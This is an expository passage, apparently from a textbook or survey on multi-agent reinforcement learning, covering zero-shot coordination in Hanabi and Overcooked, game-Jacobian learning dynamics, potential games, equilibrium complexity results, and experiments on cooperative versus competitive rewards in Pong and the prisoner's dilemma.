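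A game with ten levers shows how a joint policy that earns more in training can earn less with unfamiliar partners. Two players get a reward only if they pick the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play learn to pick the same one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs choose different ones. Two agents that haven't trained together and each pick one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9, so they earn 0.11 on average. If both pick the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they always earn 0.9.

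Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. A symmetry $\phi$ relabels parts of the game without changing the rules or rewards, such as swapping two of the equal levers or two colours in Hanabi. While self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the expected return of the two policies, Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where training draws $\phi$ at random. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label fails under most relabellings, so the agents learn to avoid it.

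Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods for two-player Hanabi. Two of the methods added a second task, predicting whether a card was playable, which encourages agents to rely on information that any partner would understand:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
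| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four look equally good in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and some secret codes still work after relabelling. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) restricts agents' interpretations more directly by training them to read a partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which prevents them from relying on private meanings. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, while the first level of Off-Belief Learning scored 20.52 and 20.41. Off-Belief Learning almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play, but its self-play score was about 3.5 points lower than Other-Play's.

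### Human partners

People are unfamiliar partners who have their own conventions. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of those games, respectively.

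In Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver meals in a cramped kitchen, partners have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. But they did significantly worse when paired with a simple model of human play than agents trained with that model did. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with the model did better because they adapted to what their partner did.

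Later research tried to prepare agents for many kinds of partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in one kitchen. It was the only one of the study's four agents to beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played with agents from six training methods, and the method that varied both the partners and the kitchens did best.

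### Strangers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers introduced Overcooked V2, a harder version of Overcooked, and existing methods performed badly on it. In one layout, where partners have to agree on a convention during the game, self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with partners they had not trained with. Other-Play agents scored 121 and −3. Many researchers concluded that further progress would need new algorithms.

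Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, obtained much better results with general-purpose language models. They gave each model a description of the game and two hours to write a policy as a computer program, which then played without the model's help. They told the model to make the program work well with independently written partners, but the model could test it only by having it play with itself. In the same layout, programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 with separately written programs from the same model. Coding agents had the best cross-play scores in all six layouts and in every tested version of Yokai, another cooperative card game. Programs by different models also worked well together.

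Two-player Hanabi was a more mixed success. Chirra and colleagues tested each method with bots that had learned from human games and with a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
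| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Extra randomness during training almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but agents trained this way were among the worst at playing with the human-like bots. Separate runs of one algorithm can converge on the same conventions even when people use different ones. A high cross-play score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers in general.

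The hybrid in the last row is a neural network trained through self-play, with an added reward for agreeing with a program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had read the conventions, so the reward pushed the network towards them, while self-play made the network more skilful. The hybrid scored higher with the convention bot than two copies of the bot did together.

Language models may coordinate well partly because they were trained on similar text, which gives them a shared sense of what is obvious. Some may also have been trained on text about the games. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, and its programs beat all the earlier methods on them. The coding agents also did well in two new layouts. Chirra and colleagues did not test the agents with live human partners.

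Most cross-play tests pair agents that come from one team's code, which could make coordination look easier than it is. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this for Other-Play in the game Yokai by varying implementation details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired within the same implementation and 4.85 when paired across implementations. This supports the usual test, but only for one algorithm in one game, and all the implementations came from a single research group.

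### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, which play well against opponents they have never met. The reason is that equilibrium policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable. Suppose that $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are two equilibria, and let $U$ be agent 1's expected return, which agent 2 tries to make small. Since each policy is a best reply to the other one in its pair,

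$$U(x, y) \ge U(x', y) \ge U(x', y') \ge U(x, y') \ge U(x, y).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the values in it are equal. An agent that learned $x$ can therefore play an opponent that learned $y'$ in a different training run without lowering either one's payoff.

The equilibria of the pure coordination game are not interchangeable, because two agents earn nothing if one plays its action from (A, A) and the other plays its action from (B, B).

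When agents share an objective, an equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee an agent its expected return if its partner makes an unexpected move. In the climbing game, an agent that plays A expecting 11 gets −30 if its partner plays B. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game does guarantee at least its expected return against every opponent, because an opponent that deviates can only hurt itself or make no difference. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone.

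## What happens to learning when the objectives differ?

The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, but learners may not reach one. When agents with a shared return follow their policy gradients, they all climb the same function. Agents with separate returns may have no common function to climb, so they can circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it. A matrix of second derivatives of the agents' returns shows when this can happen.

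### The game Jacobian

Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $J_i(\theta)$ its expected return, which depends on every agent's parameters. If each agent follows the gradient of its own return, the parameters together move in the direction

$$g(\theta) = \left[\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1,\ \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2,\ \dots,\ \nabla_{\theta_N} J_N\right].$$

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, analyse this kind of learning by differentiating the stacked vector once more. For two agents with one parameter each, $x$ and $y$, the result is

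$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 J_1}{\partial x^2} & \dfrac{\partial^2 J_1}{\partial x\,\partial y} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial y\,\partial x} & \dfrac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial y^2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the game Jacobian. Its diagonal entries measure how an agent's gradient changes with its own parameter, and the other two measure how it changes with the other agent's parameter. Like any square matrix, $M$ splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$:

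$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top}), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^{\top}).$$

If the agents share a return $J$, both off-diagonal entries are the same second derivative of $J$, so $A$ is zero. The stacked vector is then the gradient of $J$, so learning is gradient ascent on $J$.

Now put an equilibrium at the origin, where the gradients are zero, and let $z = (x, y)$ be the agents' position nearby. The stacked gradient there is approximately $Mz$. With very small steps, the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

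$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\|z\|^2 = 2 z^{\top} M z = 2 z^{\top} S z,$$

because $z^{\top} A z$ is zero for every antisymmetric matrix. At any moment, therefore, only $S$ moves the agents closer to the equilibrium or further from it, while $A$ moves them sideways.

### Two examples

Suppose both agents learn from the shared return

$$J(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}xy.$$

Agent 1's gradient is $-x + y/2$ and agent 2's is $-y + x/2$, so

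$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the part of $z$ along the direction (1, 1) by 0.95 and the part along (1, −1) by 0.85. Both parts shrink, so the agents converge to (0, 0), which gives the highest return.

In the other example, agent 1's return is $xy$ and agent 2's is $-xy$. The gradients are $y$ and $-x$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

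which has no symmetric part at all. One update takes $(x, y)$ to $(x + 0.1y,\ y - 0.1x)$. The squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) becomes

$$(x + 0.1y)^2 + (y - 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2),$$

so it grows by 1% at every step. Starting from (1, 0), the agents are these distances from the equilibrium:

| Step | Shared return | Returns $xy$ and $-xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
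| 50 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 1.64 |

The agents with opposed returns circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. With infinitely small steps, they would stay on a circle. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) compare this to a physical system that conserves energy, with $(x^2 + y^2)/2$ as the energy. Each actual update is a straight line, though, so it takes the agents outside the circle. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't make the agents converge. At a step size of 0.01, their distance from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps is 1.05.

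The same cycle occurs in Matching Pennies, where two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If agent 1 shows heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + x$ and agent 2 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + y$, agent 1's expected reward is $4xy$. When agent 2 favours heads, agent 1 learns to favour heads too, which gives agent 2 a reason to switch to tails.

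Rotation depends on whether the agents' influences on each other's gradients match, not on whether their returns add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues give examples of rotation in games that aren't zero-sum and of zero-sum games without rotation. If a zero-sum game has returns $-(x^2+y^2)$ for one agent and $x^2+y^2$ for the other, neither agent's gradient depends on the other's parameter, so nothing rotates.

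Most games have both parts. Suppose each agent also receives a small penalty for moving away from zero, so that the returns are $xy - x^2/20$ and $-xy - y^2/20$. The symmetric part pulls the agents inwards, and after 100 steps of size 0.1 they are 0.61 from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.3, they spiral outwards again and are 4.6 away after 100 steps. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore warn that strong rotation can force learners to take very small steps even where they converge.

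### Where the shared-reward argument breaks

The coagent policy gradient theorem depends on every sub-agent learning from the same return. If one sub-agent gets a different reward, each sub-agent's local update is still, on average, the gradient of its own return with respect to its own parameters. But the local gradients, concatenated into one vector, are no longer guaranteed to be the gradient of any single function.

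The example with returns $xy$ and $-xy$ shows this. A function $F$ with the right gradient would need $\partial F/\partial x = y$ and $\partial F/\partial y = -x$. The first condition gives $F = xy + c(y)$ for some function $c$, so $\partial F/\partial y = x + c'(y)$, which cannot equal $-x$ for every $x$. In general, a smooth vector field can be a gradient only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric.

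Without a common function, there is also no guarantee of improvement. After a small joint step of size $\eta$, agent $i$'s return changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\|\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i\|^2 + \eta \sum_{j \ne i} \nabla_{\theta_j} J_i \cdot \nabla_{\theta_j} J_j.$$

The first term is agent $i$'s gain from its own update. It is a squared length, so it is never negative. The sum is the effect of the other agents' updates on agent $i$'s return. If all agents have the same return, every term in the sum is also a squared length, so the return cannot fall when the step is small enough. If the returns differ, the sum can be negative and larger in magnitude than agent $i$'s own gain, so agent $i$'s return can fall.

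In the earlier network with one hidden unit, a joint step of size 0.1 on the shared return raised that return from 0.55 to 0.625. If the hidden unit follows its private reward for outputting 0 instead, the same step takes its probability of outputting 1 from 0.5 down to 0.4, while the output unit improves to 0.85 and 0.35 as before. The network's return is then

$$0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.55.$$

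The hidden unit's update has cancelled everything the output unit gained. This network's Jacobian is not symmetric, so the units are not guaranteed to avoid cycling. Whether they cycle depends on the game. In this one they won't, because the hidden unit will settle on 0 and the output unit can learn to do well with that input.

### Potential games

Agents don't need identical rewards to climb a common function. In a potential game, one function $\Phi$ tracks what every agent gains by changing its own policy:

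$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Equivalently, each agent's return is $\Phi$ plus a term that its own policy cannot affect. That term does not change the agent's gradient, so the stacked gradient is the gradient of $\Phi$ and the Jacobian is symmetric.

The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, even though the agents' interests conflict. We can set $\Phi$ to 0 when both agents cooperate. An agent that defects alone raises its reward from 3 to 5, so $\Phi$ is 2 when exactly one defects. If the other agent then also defects, it raises its own reward from 0 to 1, so $\Phi$ is 3 when both defect.

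*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) extends this idea to games with states. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if the equation above holds for the agents' long-run returns from every starting state. It isn't enough for the rewards in each state to form a potential game. Suppose two agents receive no reward in the first state. If their actions match, they move to a state that gives agent 1 a positive reward and agent 2 a negative one, and otherwise to a state that does the reverse. The agents can't change the immediate rewards within any state, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the whole game is Matching Pennies with delayed rewards, so it is not a Markov potential game. Conversely, some Markov potential games contain states where the immediate rewards are zero-sum.

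In a Markov potential game, agents that each follow the gradient of their own return reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone. The proof requires each agent to see the full state and to have a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state. Under these conditions, an agent that can't improve its return with a small change to its policy can't improve it with a large one either, which rules out a kind of local optimum that Peshkin and colleagues found in more restricted policies.

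Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, allow objectives that aren't sums of rewards, such as covering an area evenly or imitating an expert. The amount of learning needed depends heavily on what the agents can measure:

| Result | What agents learn from | Learning needed | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations | 4 times |
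| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled gradients | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ iterations | 64 times |
| Barakat and colleagues | A simulator that can start from any state | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples | 16 times |
| Barakat and colleagues | Ordinary play | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples | 32 times |

These rates leave out constants that depend on the game and can be very large.

Agents with incomplete observations need stronger assumptions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves convergence without communication if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state, although rewards may still depend on all agents. Old observations must also lose relevance quickly, so that an agent can act on a short window of recent history. The resources required then grow somewhat faster than any polynomial, but not exponentially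 with the number of agents.

### When the potential is only approximate

Few practical games have an exact potential. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, therefore allow any agent's gain to differ from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. They prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a potential for some $\alpha$. Any joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is then an $\alpha$-equilibrium, which is a useful guarantee only when $\alpha$ is small.

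The framework suits teams whose members have slightly different preferences. Let agent $i$'s reward be a common reward plus a private term that is never larger than $\kappa$ in either direction. Guo and colleagues show that

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives 200, although rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to only 100. A simpler argument, with the team's common return as $\Phi$, gives a better bound. The private terms raise or lower an agent's return by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so a change of policy can shift their total by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 here. That agrees with the numerical estimates by Guo and colleagues, in which $\alpha$ grew much more slowly with $\gamma$ than one would expect from their formula. Small private rewards therefore do limited damage to the incentives in a team, though the damage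 grows as the agents give more weight to future rewards.

Guo and colleagues also analyse independent gradient learners that know the exact value of each action. They take the most that any agent could have gained by deviating and average it over training. Their bound on this average falls as training continues, but only to a floor proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so reducing $\alpha$ to a quarter of its value would halve the floor.

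*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) drops the assumption of exact values. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own realised costs, but not the other agents' actions. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the bound on the average gain from deviating falls as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps, up to a remaining error. If they update continually from one sample per step, it falls as $T^{-2/15}$, again up to an error. Halving the part of the bound that shrinks takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and about 180 times as many in the second. The remaining error depends on $\alpha$, on bias in the agents' estimates and on how strongly one agent can influence the next state. The proof also assumes that every state keeps recurring as long as the agents explore.

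These conditions are most plausible where many agents share resources and no single agent has much effect. Etesami's main example is a set of job owners who each choose a machine and learn from their own delays. $\alpha$ would usually be too large for the result to be informative when two strong rivals react to each other's every move.

### Zero-sum games: averages and last policies

The agents with returns $xy$ and $-xy$ move away from their equilibrium, but their average position approaches it. After 100 steps they are 1.64 away, while the average of their positions before each step is 0.26 away. In a two-player zero-sum game with one state, many learning rules guarantee that the agents' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium if the step sizes suit the length of training.

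An average of policies is less convenient than a single good policy. Averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't in general average their behaviour, so a program may have to store old policies and pick one at random before each game. Results about averages also don't describe how the agents behave while they learn. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, where the current policies approach an equilibrium.

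The extragradient method is one way to achieve it. Each agent takes a provisional step, computes its gradient there, and then uses that gradient to step from its original position. In the example, agent 1 would normally use the gradient $y$. After a provisional step with step size 0.1, $y$ has become $y - 0.1x$, so agent 1 uses that instead. Likewise, agent 2 uses $-x - 0.1y$ instead of $-x$. The extra terms pull both agents inwards, exactly as the small costs did in the earlier example, and after 100 steps the distance is 0.61. Optimistic methods get almost the same effect by using the previous gradient to predict the next one.

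Letcher and colleagues remove the rotation more directly with symplectic gradient adjustment, which follows $g - \lambda A^{\top} g$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the correction points straight at the equilibrium. They tested the method on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. On a target with 16 clusters, ordinary simultaneous gradient steps failed completely, while the adjusted steps converged quickly. In other games, the correction can push learners towards an unstable point if $\lambda$ has the wrong sign. The method also requires agents to share information about how their gradients affect one another, which competitors are unlikely to do.

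Regularisation works without such cooperation. Each agent's objective includes a penalty on policies that make any action very improbable, which adds an inward pull to the symmetric part of the Jacobian. The penalty also shifts the equilibrium, so it has to shrink as learning continues. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses this approach for two agents that learn during one continuous run without seeing each other's actions. A pair of critics estimates future rewards at different speeds, and the penalty shrinks more slowly when those estimates lag behind.

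With Zhang's algorithm, the agents' current policies approach equilibrium at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. The best earlier rate in the same setting was slightly worse than $T^{-1/9}$, at which halving the error takes more than 500 times as many. Zhang assumes that under any pair of fixed policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below some limit, which excludes games where a player can avoid certain positions forever.

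The same learning rule can work when agents' interests are fully opposed and when they are identical. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) presents a rule that gives each agent a fast critic that tracks recent payoffs, a slow critic that estimates long-term value, and a policy that moves gradually towards the best reply. The rule converges to an approximate equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum games and in games where any number of agents share a reward. The remaining error is proportional to how much the agents explore.

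The proofs that agents' value estimates converge differ between zero-sum and shared-reward games. All equilibria of a two-agent zero-sum game have the same value, so the estimates have a single target. With a shared reward, equilibria can have different values, and the usual proof that repeated updates bring estimates closer together may fail. Donmez and colleagues therefore need another argument to show that the estimates converge.

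### Equilibria that gradient learners avoid

Between these extremes, gradient learners may miss an equilibrium even if they start right next to it. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, show this for a standard model from control engineering. Several controllers act on one system, whose state $z$ changes according to

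$$z_{t+1} = F z_t + \sum_i B_i u_{i,t}.$$

The matrices $F$ and $B_i$ describe the system, and $u_{i,t}$ is controller $i$'s action. Each controller's cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and its own action, and each controller has its own weights. Each controller's action is a fixed linear function of the state. The problem is easy with one controller because policy gradient reaches the best policy.

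Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the learners' gradients all vanish only at Nash equilibria, so the learners cannot stop anywhere else. But an equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, which attracts the learners from some directions and repels them in others. From almost every starting point near such an equilibrium, the learners move away from it, however small their steps.

A saddle point is less of a problem for a team. Learners that leave the fair-coin equilibrium of the pure coordination game, for example, move towards a better outcome. In a game with separate objectives, leaving an equilibrium doesn't have to improve anything, and if it is the only one, the learners have no other to reach. Mazumdar and colleagues easily generated many two-player games with such saddle points. In simulations, the learners fell into stable cycles, and the average of a cycle was not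 an equilibrium either, so averaging, which helps in zero-sum games, does not work in every game.

Some changes to the problem restore convergence:

- In zero-sum games of this type, one player can lead and the other respond. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that this reaches the equilibrium.
- With enough random disturbance in the system and a fixed number of steps, a natural-gradient method converges even when the costs are general-sum, according to Etesami's review of the field.
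- In a continuous-time version, *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) uses an approximate potential to analyse controllers that each respond only to their own state. They converge to an exact equilibrium if their influences on one another are symmetric, and to an approximate one otherwise.

### Limits on every algorithm

A better learning rule might avoid the cycles, but no rule can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game unless all the problems in a large class called PPAD can be solved efficiently. These problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD. This is true even for games with two players and a single table of payoffs, which are a special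 case of Markov games.

One response is to look for a weaker kind of equilibrium, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and follow its own policy. A linear program can find such an equilibrium efficiently in a one-shot game. Independent learners can also reach one, in the sense that their history of play as a whole comes to satisfy this condition.

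Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that this advantage disappears in games with states if the policies must be stationary, meaning that they depend on the current state but not on the time. Finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns. The problem remains hard when the discount factor and the level of accuracy are fixed, so the difficulty does not depend on players being extremely patient or on the solution being extremely precise.

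When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so the mediator has no simultaneous actions to coordinate and the weaker equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium. This left open whether computing an equilibrium is easier when both players act at once. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that it can be just as hard, even if each player has two actions and only one player controls the next state.

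Policies that can also depend on the time step avoid this obstacle. Someone who knows the game can compute such policies by working backwards from a distant last step, solving a one-shot game for every state at each step. For agents that have to learn the game, Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that needs samples in proportion to the number of agents, provided the agents share a source of random numbers.

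*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) obtains a similar result by restricting the transitions instead of the rewards. Each agent's actions affect only its own state, but its reward can depend in any way on the states and actions of all agents. The agents' history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of about $T^{-1/2}$. Their current policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium only under a further condition that ensures the agents' gradients together point towards it.

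Hardness results concern the worst case, and many games are easy. But the results explain why every convergence theorem above assumes something special about the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also points out that, however much computing time is available, no learning rule in which each agent ignores the others' rewards can lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Converging to a bad outcome

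Convergence to an equilibrium also says nothing about how good the equilibrium is. In the prisoner's dilemma, let $p$ and $q$ be the agents' probabilities of cooperating. Agent 1's expected reward is

$$1 - p + 4q - pq,$$

so its gradient is $-(1+q)$, which is always negative. Agent 2's gradient is $-(1+p)$. The Jacobian is symmetric, the potential is $3 - p - q - pq$, and the learners converge from every starting point.

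Suppose both agents begin by cooperating with probability 0.9, which earns each an average reward of 2.89. With a step size of 0.1, they stop cooperating altogether after seven steps. At every step, the potential rises and each agent's reward falls. By the end, the potential has risen from 0.39 to its maximum of 3, and each agent's reward has fallen to 1.

Shared rewards rule out this failure because the return itself is then the potential. Learners can still settle on a worse equilibrium, as in the climbing game. With separate rewards, agents may also disagree about which equilibrium is best, and the theorems don't determine which one they will reach. Opponent-shaping learners try to influence which equilibrium is reached by taking account of how their actions affect what others learn.

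## How do agents behave when each is trained on its own reward?

Agents with separate rewards treat one another differently depending on the rewards, the learning algorithm and the environment. To isolate the effect of the rewards, an experiment has to keep the algorithm and the environment fixed.

### Pong on a scale from competition to cooperation

*Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017) trained two agents, each on its own reward, to play the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores by getting the ball past the other. A separate deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, controlled each paddle. Each network's only input was the screen image, and it could move its paddle up or down, keep it still, or serve.

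The player who missed the ball always received −1. The player who scored received $\rho$, which ranged from 1 to −1 across the experiments. If the players are equally good, these rewards have the following consequences:

| Scorer's reward $\rho$ | Average reward per point, $(\rho - 1)/2$ | Advantage of scoring over missing, $\rho + 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.75 | −0.875 | 0.25 |
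| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum at $\rho = 1$ and fully cooperative at $\rho = -1$, where both players lose a point whenever either one misses. Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the training signal was equally strong in every version. Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten test games. The main measures were hits per rally and the time the scoring player took to serve again.

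The competitive pair learned to serve quickly and often hit the ball at an angle, bouncing it off the walls. The cooperative pair kept the ball in play much longer. In their most stable strategy, both paddles moved to the upper edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across. A paddle at the edge can move in only one direction, so occasional random actions did less harm.

When $\rho$ was positive, agents took longer to serve as the reward for scoring fell, which lowered the average reward per point. When $\rho$ was zero or negative, a new rally could only bring losses, so the agents never chose to serve. Play resumed only when a random action restarted it, after about 400 steps on average. The cooperative reward therefore led agents both to prolong rallies and to avoid starting them, since both reduce the number of lost balls.

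Rally length depended more on the advantage of scoring over missing. It rose abruptly only near the cooperative end of the scale, at $\rho = -0.75$. (The article's text has 0.75, but a figure caption gives the negative value for the cooperative strategy.) For any negative $\rho$, both agents would do best to keep the ball in play forever. But if one is likely to miss soon, each is better off if the other misses. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that agents who can't yet sustain a rally therefore compete for the smaller penalty.

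The game and the algorithm were the same throughout, so the overall trend is good evidence that the rewards affected the agents' behavior. The exact position of the jump is less certain, because the repetitions were test games rather than separate training runs.

Under the competitive reward, an agent trained against another learner beat one trained against Pong's built-in opponent by 21 to 2 on average. The first agent also beat three of four versions of a hand-coded player and narrowly lost to the strongest, while the second lost to all four.

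### Individual rewards or the group's average

The Pong study changed which outcomes brought rewards. A designer can also reward the same outcomes but pool the rewards, which affects how easily agents learn. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo compared individual rewards with the group's average in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012; online copy dated 2018).

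The agents moved among nine connected cells. Two scripted characters, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards in the cells. Each reward halved at every step until an agent collected it, and agents in the same cell split its reward. The agents learned using Q-learning or one of two related algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. In one condition each agent received the reward it had collected, and in the other every agent received the group's average.

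When the three learners shared the environment with an agent that moved at random, they did badly even with individual rewards, scoring below 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Averaging the rewards lowered their scores further. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of credit assignment, since an averaged reward also depends on the other agents' moves. The random agent makes credit assignment harder by adding noise that never declines.

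Averaging the agents' rewards raised the scores slightly when there was no random agent and training lasted 100,000 steps. With individual rewards, Q-learning and SARSA had scored close to 0.2 and QV-learning about 0.1. SARSA gained the most from averaging and QV-learning the least. Averaging may have helped because agents with a pooled reward gain by spreading out over different cells, even if some of those cells are not the best ones.

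Pooling rewards can therefore give agents a better objective but a worse training signal. The experiment doesn't show exactly when the better objective outweighs the worse signal, because the groups without the random agent also trained for longer and had fewer situations to learn about. The learners kept a separate estimate for each arrangement of the cells' contents, and an extra agent can multiply the number of arrangements by up to nine.

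Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also set a team of two Q-learners against a team of two SARSA learners, where teammates pooled their rewards. The teams did about equally well, but within each team one member usually scored around 0.13 and the other close to zero. This resembles the lazy agent problem. However, they sorted the members into better and worse after each run, which would produce some gap even between equally capable agents.

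### One dilemma, different learners

Gradient learners that ignore the past always end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Q-learners with the same rewards sometimes cooperate, depending on what they remember and how they explore.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, first tested Q-learners against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. All the learners found the best response. With the rewards used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects) and a discount factor of 0.9, these are the returns against Tit-for-Tat:

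- Always cooperating earns $3/(1 - 0.9) = 30$.
- Always defecting earns $5 + 0.9/(1 - 0.9) = 14$.
- Alternating between the two, starting with defection, earns $5/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 26.3$.

A selfish agent should therefore cooperate, because its opponent's future behaviour depends on what it does now.

Learning was harder when the opponent was another Q-learner. Neither agent began with a strategy that encouraged cooperation, and each had to adapt while the other was changing. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables instead of recurrent neural networks, and longer periods of exploration did best. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* that agents with no memory of past rounds always learned to defect.

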